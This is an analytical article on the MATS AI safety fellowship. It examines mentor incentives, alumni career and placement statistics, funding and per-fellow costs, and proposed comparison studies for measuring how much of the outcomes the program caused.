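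Ngo blamed incentives more than the fellows themselves, because even if a mentor wants a fellow to spend the time thinking, the fellow's career benefits most from a project that employers can easily recognize and judge. He contrasted this with his own 2017 internship under Owain Evans, when he spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety. He produced some blog posts and nothing that looked very impressive, but he believed the internship had helped him think more deeply afterwards.

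MATS had faced a similar complaint in 2023. A third of that summer's final projects evaluated or demonstrated model behavior, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. A commenter worried that projects with quick, clear feedback were crowding out more speculative and neglected ones. MATS replied that research that often "touches reality" usually has the highest expected value, and that it also supported speculative work, including agent foundations. It said that its funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors, and that it was looking for other funders so it could support more speculative work.

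Habryka, who had been arguing with Kidd about the quality of fellows, told Ngo he could be excited about a program like MATS that aimed at an ambitious understanding of intelligence. Another reader thought this sounded like PIBBSS, a separate fellowship. A self-described atypical applicant, with no PhD or coding skills, had found it very hard to locate mentors who would make room for thinking and writing before settling on a thesis, because most seemed to want to test a specific hypothesis. This suggests that the pressure to choose a hypothesis early begins with how streams describe themselves, before fellows have any results.

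Kidd did not dispute that most fellows run experiments. Elsewhere in the discussion, he suggested that demand for people with broader ideas might rise as AI takes over more experimental work and makes theoretical ideas easier to test. He also doubted that fellows were under much pressure to compete for the extension, since MATS had accepted 75% of the previous cohort. The publication tracker supports that figure, with 75 of the 96 people listed for Summer 2025 going on to the extension. But Ngo's point was about careers, and fellows who get the extension still have to look for a job afterwards.

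Posters also show the work at an early stage, because most fellows develop it further in the extension. The published list contains many benchmarks, which fit Ngo's description, but also some attempts to explain how models think. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), the fellow Pierre Beckmann and two co-authors studied a model trained on random routes through Manhattan. They found that it represented streets, intersections and its own position, and that its navigation errors arose because its representations of different intersections interfered with one another. Other researchers had taken those errors as a sign that the model had no coherent map.

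As a small test, Ngo chose fellows for his latest MATS cohort who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling that they had to produce anything. He did not yet know how it would turn out.

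## Where alumni work afterwards

Ngo thought fellows chose shallow projects partly because they needed to impress employers. Most alumni go on to work in AI safety, but the share depends on who is in the sample and what counts as safety work. MATS has surveyed its alumni twice and also looks up their jobs. Christopher Clay, who studied nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, collected another set of career records from outside MATS.

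| Source | Period | People covered | Method | Share in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MATS survey | Early to mid-2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni of the first four cohorts | Voluntary questionnaire | 78% |
| Second MATS survey | Third quarter of 2025 | 123 people, of whom MATS analyzed 106 | Voluntary questionnaire | 83% to 100%, depending on the cohort |
| MATS career tracking | 2025 and 2026 | All alumni who finished before a cut-off year | MATS looks up each person | 80%, later 75% |
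| Clay's dataset | One summer | 218 MATS profiles among 647 from nine fellowships | AI tools and Clay's own judgment | Close to the MATS figure, for all nine fellowships together |

### The 2024 survey and the people who did not answer

MATS's first survey covered the cohorts from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 56 people (78%). One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. The highest qualification was a master's degree for 40% of respondents and a PhD for 20%.

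The other 85 alumni did not answer, so the share of all 157 who worked on alignment could be anywhere from 36% (56/157, if none of the 85 did) to 90% (141/157, if all of them did). Both extremes are unlikely. If those who did not answer were half as likely as the others to work on alignment, the overall share would be about 57%.

The true figure was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS's publication records support this, showing a much lower publication rate for the winter 2023–24 cohort than its survey respondents reported. But some people with demanding safety jobs probably ignored the survey too, so the gap may be small.

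The 78% also combines people in very different situations. More than a third of the 56 were independent researchers, who mostly live on grants and have no employer. Some people choose this, but others do it while they look for a job. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful and had been applying for safety positions for years.

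Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If the others accepted offers at the same rate, about 25 people, or a third of all respondents, found a job this way. Of all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would be valuable and 46% wanted introductions to research collaborators.

### The 2025 survey and its "frontier lab" column

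The second survey received responses from every cohort up to the extension that followed Summer 2025. MATS analyzed only the people whose application data it held, which excludes the first three cohorts. The table combines fellows who stopped after the research phase with those who stayed for the extension.

| Cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organization | At a "frontier lab" | Received funding after MATS |
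|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 100% | 78% | 65% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 93% | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 97% | 94% | 21% |

The two employer columns overlap for the whole sample, as they do for the extension fellows, so they cannot both describe people's main jobs. The percentages convert to 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must be in both columns. Even if a company such as Google DeepMind or Anthropic counts as both, it is hard to believe that four in five respondents worked at one.

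This is even clearer in the Summer 2025 figures, which put all 18 respondents on that cohort's extension in the frontier lab column, although the extension had only just begun. Some respondents may have named their mentor's employer, or people may have been able to tick any type of organization they had worked with. The analysis may also contain an error.

The figures for safety organizations have a similar problem. In MATS's written summary, the share working at safety nonprofits and companies is 50% to 80% or more, but in its table no cohort is below 83%. Even the lower range is based on volunteers, only about 28% of the 446 alumni MATS had at the time.

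Nine in ten respondents from the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts had received funding after MATS, compared with about three in ten from winter 2024–25. Recent alumni have had less time to win grants, and the drop may also reflect MATS's switch to paying for the extension itself. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that recent alumni were doing worse.

### MATS's own tracking

After MATS published the 2024 results, a reader asked how many alumni worked at the large AI companies. MATS replied that the survey data were incomplete, but that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, since this was usually public. The percentages in its recent calls for applicants appear to come from that research.

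This is stronger evidence than either survey because it does not depend on who replies. Someone who has left AI safety and ignores MATS's emails may still have a public professional profile or appear on an employer's website. The main uncertainty is how MATS classifies jobs. It has not published its rules, the underlying list or the number of people it could not find. It also uses the results to attract applicants and donors, which gives it a reason to classify doubtful cases generously.

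Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some of them were independent researchers with grants. "Permanent jobs" is therefore too strong a description. In the 2024 survey, leaving out independent researchers would have cut the share in safety from 78% to 49%, though the effect is probably smaller now. The 80% also includes security work and presumably safety staff at AI companies. It is unclear whether MATS counts PhD students whose research is only partly about safety, or fellows it still supports on the extension.

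Kidd also said that 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity, which would leave about nine of the 446 without work. Three of the 18 alumni MATS surveyed five months after the spring 2024 extension were unemployed, but both figures could be right because those three had another year to find work.

### From 80% to 75%

MATS lowered its headline figure in 2026, but it also changed the group of people the figure describes.

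| Where MATS published it | Alumni in total | Group described | Share in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Winter 2026 (autumn 2025) | More than 450 | Finished before 2025 | 80% |
| Call for Summer 2026 (deadline January 2026) | 446 | All alumni | About 80% |
| Call for Autumn 2026 (deadline June 2026) | 527 | Finished before 2025 | 80% |
| Call for Winter 2027 (August 2026) | 631 | Finished before 2026 | 75% |

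The second row is probably a loose version of the first, because MATS was again using the narrower group a few months later. An archived 2026 copy of MATS's home page also gives 80% for all alumni, when there were 527 of them and many had only just finished the program. It is therefore safer to apply the 80% only to people who finished before 2025.

MATS has not published a reason for the fall to 75%. Adding the two 2025 cohorts could explain it even if no older alumni left the field. MATS had 446 alumni who finished before 2026, and 75% of them is about 335 people. The two 2025 cohorts had 175 places, so roughly 270 to 300 people had finished earlier, depending on how many attended twice. If 80% of the earlier group still worked in safety, about two-thirds of the newer alumni would have to do so for the overall figure to be 75%.

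A share of two-thirds is plausible for people who finished recently, since some were still looking for work when their extensions ended. But the same 75% could result if the newer alumni had done better and some older ones had left. MATS could show which explanation is right by publishing the share for each cohort at a fixed time after the program, such as one year.

### Clay's dataset

Clay analyzed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and ERA. The sample included 218 MATS profiles, about half the number of alumni MATS had in January 2026 (446). Clay used AI tools to extract the information, then personally judged whether each person worked in AI safety.

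The overall share was close to MATS's own figure, which one reader found surprisingly high. This gives MATS's tracking a little independent support. Clay had no formal definition of safety work, called the results directional, and published the comparison for all nine fellowships combined. People whose profiles are easy to find may also be more likely to have stayed in the field.

Clay's data are more informative about what people do between fellowships. Of the 218 MATS participants, 33 (15%) had completed another fellowship before MATS, and 15 (7%) completed one afterwards. ERA had almost the reverse pattern, with 10% before and 20% after. The programs that shared the most participants with MATS were SPAR, which offers part-time research projects (13 people), AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA, a technical training course (seven). MATS therefore tends to come late in a series of programs, and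 few of its alumni need another one before they find a job. A second fellowship is not always a sign of failure, because changing careers may take some people six months instead of three, as one commenter on Clay's findings pointed out.

### Companies, nonprofits, government and universities

MATS names many employers of its alumni but does not say how many work for each one or in each sector. Sorting the employers by type gives an idea of the range.

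| Type of employer | Examples MATS gives |
|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta AI |
| Government | UK AISI |
| Nonprofits and smaller safety organizations | Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research, RAND's technology policy center, the Alignment Research Center, FAR.AI, MIRI, LawZero |
| Universities | The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Mila in Montreal, David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern, Max Tegmark's group at MIT |

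The best available count comes from the call for Winter 2026, where MATS wrote that more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". The list mixes companies, a government institute and nonprofits, so the share at AI companies is unclear.

The sentence refers to alumni who finished before 2025, and 80% of that group is about 215 to 240 people. If at least 200 of them worked for an organization, at most about 40 were independent, or roughly 15% of the group, compared with 29% of respondents in 2024. Either many independent researchers found jobs in the meantime, or MATS included newer alumni in the 200.

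Profiles on MATS's home page show several routes into these jobs. Johannes Treutlein, a fellow under Evan Hubinger in the summer of 2022, began a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and then joined Anthropic in 2024 to stress-test its alignment methods. Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist after her 2023 fellowship. Joseph Bloom, who worked under Neel Nanda in the winter of 2023–24, now heads the model transparency team at UK AISI. Cody Rushing began working on AI control with Redwood Research while an undergraduate. MATS chose these profiles to advertise the program, so they may not be typical of its alumni.

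Published records show fewer alumni in government, and UK AISI is the only government body on MATS's list. One respondent in 2024 worked on AI policy in the US government and planned to stay, while another was considering moving into governance because the field lacked people with technical knowledge. The number in government may rise as fellows in the Policy & Governance track graduate.

Most alumni at universities are PhD students, some of whom enrolled before MATS. One 2024 respondent had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the extension into a thesis project. Another was a postdoc in a different subject and worked on alignment in their spare time. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

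Pay gives alumni a strong reason to choose AI companies. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior engineer at a leading AI company could expect around $350,000 a year, and that safety work paid no less. He believed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid more than $300,000 for most roles, while FAR.AI, another nonprofit, paid research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000. These were rough recollections, and he thought the FAR.AI figure might be out of date.

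Some capable alumni have trouble finding any safety job, and money does not explain why. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI was doubling, yet hiring managers told him they could not find enough people who met their standards. Once a team has grown fast, each new hire takes time from a manager who may already supervise ten or twenty people, so teams look for researchers who will soon be able to lead projects. An alumnus with one paper and good coding skills may not be at that level, which would explain why employers report a shortage while some alumni remain out of work.

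### New organizations

According to MATS, alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives, and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. MATS does not define "initiative", which may include training programs and conferences as well as research organizations and companies.

The 10% figure for founders needs the same care as the 80% figure. In autumn 2025, MATS applied it to alumni who had finished before 2025, which would mean 27 to 30 founders. By August 2026, MATS was giving 10% without a cut-off year. Applied to all 631 alumni, that would mean 63 founders, more than double the earlier number in less than a year. MATS more likely kept the old percentage and stopped mentioning the cut-off.

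Apollo Research, which is based in London and known for testing whether AI models deceive people, is the best-known organization started by MATS alumni. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had done a PhD in machine learning and worked as an independent researcher before he became one of Hubinger's fellows in the winter of 2022–23. He says on the MATS home page that the hard part of starting an organization is that the founders need to know and trust one another. He says MATS let them get to know each other and watch each other's research progress before committing to anything.

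Founders can also affect MATS's other figures. Apollo hires alumni, which adds to the number working in safety, and Hobbhahn has returned as a mentor, which gives MATS more places for fellows. This fits Kidd's case for founders in *AI safety undervalues founders*. But Apollo's success is weak evidence of how the other initiatives have done, and MATS publishes no staff numbers or survival rates for them.

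Timaeus grew more directly out of research at MATS. Jesse Hoogland, another of Hubinger's fellows that winter, became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organize two conferences, one on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how models such as neural networks learn. The conferences led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability, and Hoogland now runs Timaeus to pursue it.

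Other alumni founders took less academic routes. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi had no academic background when he joined MATS. He later worked as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release, and co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for finding ways to make models misbehave. He has since started another company, WeaveMind. Kay Kozaronek works on AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats together with AI safety specialists. MATS also names Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem, Workshop Labs and Simplex among its alumni's start-ups, and recently added Resolution.

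The count of 30 initiatives founded by alumni is hard to interpret because founders sometimes leave. Thomas Larsen continued his MATS research at MIRI, then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI progress. The Center could still be among the 30, and he would count as working in safety whether or not it survived.

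### Alumni who work on capabilities

MATS first reported that 7% of the 2024 respondents (five people) worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%. Two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the scope of the report. Another two had answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics. Including them would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because several alumni who did not work on capabilities had also answered late and would still be left out.

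Of the three remaining people, only one clearly fits the category. That person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a language model. Another described their job as both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Safety staff at the large companies generally chose the alignment category, and some chose both categories.

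Kidd later gave a much higher figure in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS. A commenter had calculated from the 2024 survey that about three alumni went into capabilities for every 100 employed in safety. Kidd replied that MATS's long-term career data showed one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs, or 12.5 for every 100.

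If the ratio has the same base as the 75% in safety, about 9% of alumni work on capabilities, or around 42 of the 446 who finished before 2026. If Kidd left out independent researchers, the share would be perhaps 7% or 8%. The remaining 15% or so would be in other jobs, academic work outside safety, or out of work.

Clay's data are compatible with this. Clay estimates that about 30 of the 647 people in the dataset had jobs at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. If all 30 were MATS alumni, they would make up 14% of the 218 MATS profiles, so 9% is possible, but only if most of the 30 were MATS alumni.

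The jump from 1.4% to about 9% may not mean that alumni have changed direction, since the survey missed more than half of the early alumni and people on capabilities teams may have been the least likely to answer. But when Kidd defended the program in 2023, he called 5 capabilities researchers in a cohort of 60 very unlikely, and the ratio he now reports implies about that many.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm one more capabilities researcher does and how much good one more safety researcher does. In 2023 Kidd thought that one additional safety researcher made up for 5 to 10 additional capabilities researchers. He now thinks the number is probably closer to 100, though he doesn't consider 10 unreasonable. By either estimate, eight safety jobs for each capabilities job do far more good than harm. A commenter in the same discussion objected that the safety jobs may also do harm,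 because alignment methods that work on current models but fail on much more capable ones may mainly help companies release powerful systems sooner. Kidd partly agrees. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, a technique that safety researchers helped develop and that made chatbots useful enough to sell. He still thinks such work is worth doing, because he expects competition to produce powerful AI anyway and wants safe systems to be good enough that people choose them. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether safety work at AI companies reduces the danger, which job counts don't measure.

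## What the program costs and how much of its results it caused

MATS's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has given the program more than $36 million since 2021, over half of it in 2025. Job counts don't measure what that money achieved, because they don't show what the fellows would have done without MATS.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, paid for most early cohorts one at a time. It gave the money to BERI at first, and later also to AI Safety Support, the charity that paid stipends. Two of the 2024 grants, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, each covered two cohorts.

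| Cohort | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (trial) | BERI | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| Winter 2022–23 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
| Winter 2022–23 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| Winter 2023–24 (probably) | BERI | $2,641,368 | Open Philanthropy |
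| Winter 2023–24 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |

The table leaves out a separate grant to BERI for Summer 2023, two grants to Conjecture totaling $702,380 for extensions in London, and $709,567 for longer extensions in 2024.

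The next award was much larger, reportedly $23.6 million over two years from May 2025. MATS lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025, almost exactly half of that. Cash donations to MATS for 2025 total about $20.9 million, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Coefficient Giving's grants. BERI gave $450,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $289,000. AI companies employ many of the mentors, but MATS lists only in-kind gifts from those companies. The largest with a stated value are $120,000 of access to OpenAI's products and $100,000 of credits from Google.

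The donations MATS lists for 2024 add up to $6.2 million. Coefficient Giving provided about 65% directly, and probably some of the $1.5 million that BERI passed on. Impala's *MATS Research Inc*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, gives revenue of $6.3 million and an operating budget of $2.9 million. It also states that no funder provided half or more of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with MATS's list. The $2.9 million understates what the program cost that year, because AI Safety Support had a separate grant for the same cohorts.

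### What one fellow costs

In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, MATS put the cost of one fellow at about $35,000, excluding staff time. The latest cohort at the time had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, which matches Summer 2023. Adding one more fellow to a cohort cost $22,400 in the winter of 2023–24 and was expected to cost $24,400 the following summer. These figures are lower presumably because an extra fellow needs little more office space and no more seminars.

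As a rough check, the funder's grants divided by the number of fellows come to about $32,500 per fellow for Summer 2022, $62,000 for the following winter, and $34,500 across Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25. The winter 2022–23 figure is high partly because the program also paid people for the online training, some of whom never went on to Berkeley. The last figure is too low because other donors also funded those cohorts.

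Costs have risen since then. The table shows the most MATS would spend directly on a Winter 2027 fellow, based on the 12-week stipend of $19,200, the weekly computing limits and the extension stipend of $7,680 a month.

| | Non-technical track | Technical track |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend, 12 weeks | $19,200 | $19,200 |
| Computing, at most | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| Research phase, at most | $43,200 | $67,200 |
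| With a 6-month extension stipend | $89,280 | $113,280 |
| With a 12-month extension stipend | $135,360 | $159,360 |

These totals exclude housing, meals, travel, staff and the computing that fellows use during the extension. Many fellows will cost less than the maximum because they will not use their whole computing budget. The extension adds more to the total than any part of the research phase, and most fellows in recent cohorts have stayed for it. Dividing the 2025 donations by that year's 175 places gives a second estimate of about $119,000 per place, which is probably too high for 2025 because some of the money was for 2026.

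MATS does not pay its mentors, so none of these figures includes their time. Mentors spend an average of three hours a week on each fellow, or about 36 hours over 12 weeks. At a salary of $350,000 a year, which Kidd gave as a junior engineer's pay at a leading AI company, those hours would be worth about $6,000. The loss is larger when the fellow's project delays research that only the mentor could do.

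### Why a placement rate does not measure effect

MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026, about 335 of 446 people, work in AI safety or security. The program's effect is the difference between that share and the unknown share who would have worked in the field anyway. If the second share is 60%, MATS added about 67 people. If it is 30%, MATS added about 200. If each fellow costs $100,000 in total, one additional person in the field costs about $670,000 in the first case and $220,000 in the second.

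The share of scholars who would have entered AI safety without MATS is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is high. MATS accepted about 4% of applicants in Summer 2025 and chose the strongest, who are also the most likely to find another way into the field.

Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argues for a second condition in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, that a placement makes the field larger only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If 40% of placed alumni would not have found safety work without MATS, and half of those alumni's jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, only 20% of the placements meet both conditions and are additional.

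Little evidence exists on the second condition. The closest Thomas-Walters found is from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 hires of people whom the employer had not otherwise been considering. She also cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that research programs will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 and that the field is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, many junior jobs would be filled anyway. But hiring managers have told Kidd that they cannot find enough good people. Both may be right if employers have plenty of junior applicants but few who could soon lead a project. Thomas-Walters proposes collecting data on how long vacancies stay open, which would help to settle this.

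Even a program that only moved people around could save employers work. A commenter on her post pointed out that employers learn something about a candidate from their admission to a selective fellowship. She agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

### What alumni think MATS changed

MATS's own evidence of what it caused comes from surveying alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" a 70% chance, MATS was responsible for between 23% and 55% of the publications, depending on how many people gave each answer. Many of the publications were LessWrong posts, which people can write without a fellowship.

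According to MATS, 10% of respondents said the program brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said it did so by one to six months, and 8% said it greatly improved a publication's quality. Alumni who had gone past a first job interview credited the program more often. Only 8% said it had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer would recognize.

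People find it difficult to say what would have happened without MATS. One respondent, who had organized two conferences on a branch of mathematics relevant to alignment, gave three answers that contradict each other: that the conferences would probably not have happened without MATS, that MATS had brought them forward by less than six months, and that it had brought them forward by more than six months.

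Some individual claims are more convincing because they are specific. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist" without it, and he had described how the founders got to know each other there. Jesse Hoogland thought that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Founders know how they met, but they cannot know whether someone else would have started a similar organization.

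The 2024 survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most important result in the report, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may therefore be presenting its skill at selecting people as the effect of the program. That is a fair warning, but the result can also suggest that the program itself matters. People willing to attend without a stipend evidently expected to gain a great deal from the mentor and the other fellows, and they would not have had either through motivation alone.

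In the 2025 survey, about as many alumni credited MATS with better skills as with a stronger résumé. Better skills make a person more useful in any job, whereas a stronger résumé may only help them win a job that another good candidate would have taken.

### What some alumni lost

The 2024 survey asked whether MATS had made any career outcome worse. Many respondents said no, and MATS published a selection of the other answers without counting them. Most of the complaints are about what people gave up to attend. One had left a job as a machine learning engineer and thought staying would have taught them more engineering, because the technical problems there were harder. Another would probably have spent more time learning to code without MATS, but thought their total time on programming would have been about the same. A PhD student said that taking time away to work on something unrelated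 had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

One respondent said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. Another called the experience slightly negative overall. It had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, although they did not blame MATS alone. A third worried that attending in 2023 would reduce their chance of a place in 2024, when they would have been better prepared.

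None of these harms is severe, but more than half of alumni did not answer, and the survey would probably miss the worst cases.

### What applicants would otherwise do

Kidd expects that without programs like MATS, newcomers would seek grants, move to a city with many safety researchers and email possible mentors, who might not reply. He also expects that organizations would find it hard to grow, even with extra money. He has said that many rejected applicants are very capable and cannot find anything better.

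In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's post, he added that MATS mainly tries to bring people into safety careers as fast as it can, although it has also made some careers possible. He reasoned that MATS pays modestly and is less prestigious than a job at an organization like Redwood Research, so the best applicants would take such a job if they could get one. This is good evidence that MATS was their best option at the time. It doesn't show how good their next best option was, or whether a fellow would have reached the same job a few months later without MATS.

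If MATS mainly helps people enter the field sooner, the placement rate is the wrong measure of its effect, even when it is accurate. Suppose 75 of 100 fellows end up in safety work, but without MATS 25 of them would never have entered the field and the other 50 would have entered a year later. Over five years, MATS adds 125 years of work from the first group and 50 from the second, or 175 in total. Crediting it with all five years of all 75 careers would give 375. The benefit of entering a year early also depends on when powerful AI arrives, which is why people who expect it soon value acceleration so highly.

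Funders have struggled with these questions too. In a review of its grants for career programs, quoted by Thomas-Walters, Coefficient Giving found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their outcomes, and it was considering a project to set clearer standards for this. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but has never published the results.

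Kidd suggested that Coefficient Giving's analysis might be better than an independent one, because few evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge a safety program's impact. He later clarified that a capable independent team would be preferable. A commenter objected that a grantmaker compares the grants available to it, which is different from measuring one organization's effect. Coefficient Giving's analyses are not public. This is a problem even if they were rigorous, because other donors and applicants cannot check them, and MATS depends on this one funder for nearly all its money.

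Kidd also argued that most of the benefit of AI safety work lies in preventing a catastrophe, which nobody can observe in advance, and that shorter-term measures can mislead. This limits any estimate of value, but researchers could still find out whether fellows get safety jobs more often than similar applicants do. That would be a large improvement on the present evidence.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

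MATS rejects many people who are almost as strong as those it admits. If the order of applicants near the admission line is mostly luck, those just below it show roughly what would have happened to those just above it without the program. Economists call the formal version a regression discontinuity design. They plot an outcome against the selection score and look for a jump at the cutoff. Some rejected applicants get in later and some people decline their offers, so the jump has to be scaled up:

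effect of attending = (difference in outcomes at the line) ÷ (difference in the share who attended)

Suppose 80% of applicants just above the admissions cutoff attend, and 10% of those just below it reapply, get in and attend. If 70% of all applicants just above the cutoff and 56% of all those just below it later work in safety, the effect of attending is the 14-point difference in safety work divided by the 70-point difference in attendance, or 20 percentage points.

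Thomas-Walters looked for such a study in 17 programs that train people for AI safety, including MATS, and found none. No program had published a comparison group of any kind or followed up its rejected applicants. She still counted MATS among the most transparent, partly because it publishes its survey response rate, which only two of the 17 do. Her post prompted ML4Good, an organization that runs short AI safety courses, to publish its own impact assessment. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good plans one for its next cohort.

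The closest thing in the field to an outside test is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which covers a part-time program that some people attend before MATS. Arb identified participants who did more safety research after the camp, then assessed whether they would have succeeded without it, to estimate how many researchers the camp added. MATS has never published such an estimate for itself. Arb's estimate, however, relies on the assessors' judgment instead of the participants', and it doesn't compare participants with rejected applicants. Arb also cautions that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, who might not have needed it.

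Comparing Empirical applicants just above and just below the Summer 2026 composite score cutoff would not show how the fellowship affected their careers. The score decided which applicants reached the mentors, but MATS found that streams almost never ranked people who had only just passed. Applicants on either side of the cutoff therefore had nearly the same chance of a place, close to zero. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also describes three other routes that let some applicants reach the mentors without the required score, which further complicates the comparison.

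The waiting list, which had 63 people that summer, is a better source for a comparison group. The most useful comparison would be within each stream, between the last people who got offers and the first who did not. The same mentor judged both groups, so this would avoid comparing the rankings of mentors who value different skills.

Some people on the waiting list will join a later cohort. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants had applied before. Others will join similar fellowships, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond the other options, including its competitors, which is what a funder deciding between programs needs to know.

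Thomas-Walters expected most programs to be too small to get a clear answer alone, and suggested pooling their data. She assumed 60 fellows per MATS cohort, and cohorts are now about twice that size. Even so, a study of one cohort, with 63 people on each side of the admission line, could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points in the share working in safety. Four such cohorts would lower that to about 12 points. MATS has application data for five cohorts and already looks up its alumni's jobs and publications. Most of the additional work would be looking up the same information for rejected applicants, which would require their consent or another legal basis for using their data. Thomas-Walters proposes checking whether each person works full time on safety 18 months after the admission decision.

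The comparison would measure the effect only on fellows who barely got in. One commenter from ML4Good objected that a program exists mainly for its few best participants, who may produce more than all the others combined. Replying to a similar comment, Thomas-Walters argued that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the effect may be largest near the admission cutoff. Hobbhahn seems to be an exception. He was already an independent researcher before MATS, so he would probably have counted as working in safety with or without it. But the program seems to have changed what he built, and a comparison of job titles would miss that.

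Another commenter, with experience in global health, suggested a stronger test in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one cohort. Kidd objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so each cohort matters, and that mentors are volunteers who would not accept fellows they had not chosen. He also said that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters answered that her version avoids these problems because it uses decisions MATS has already made.

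The commenter supported her design as an improvement but noted that an organization with all the data could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was good. Thomas-Walters recommended publicly registering the outcomes and the analysis before anyone sees the data, and having someone who does not know who attended classify people's careers. Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, but did not say whether it would include rejected applicants.
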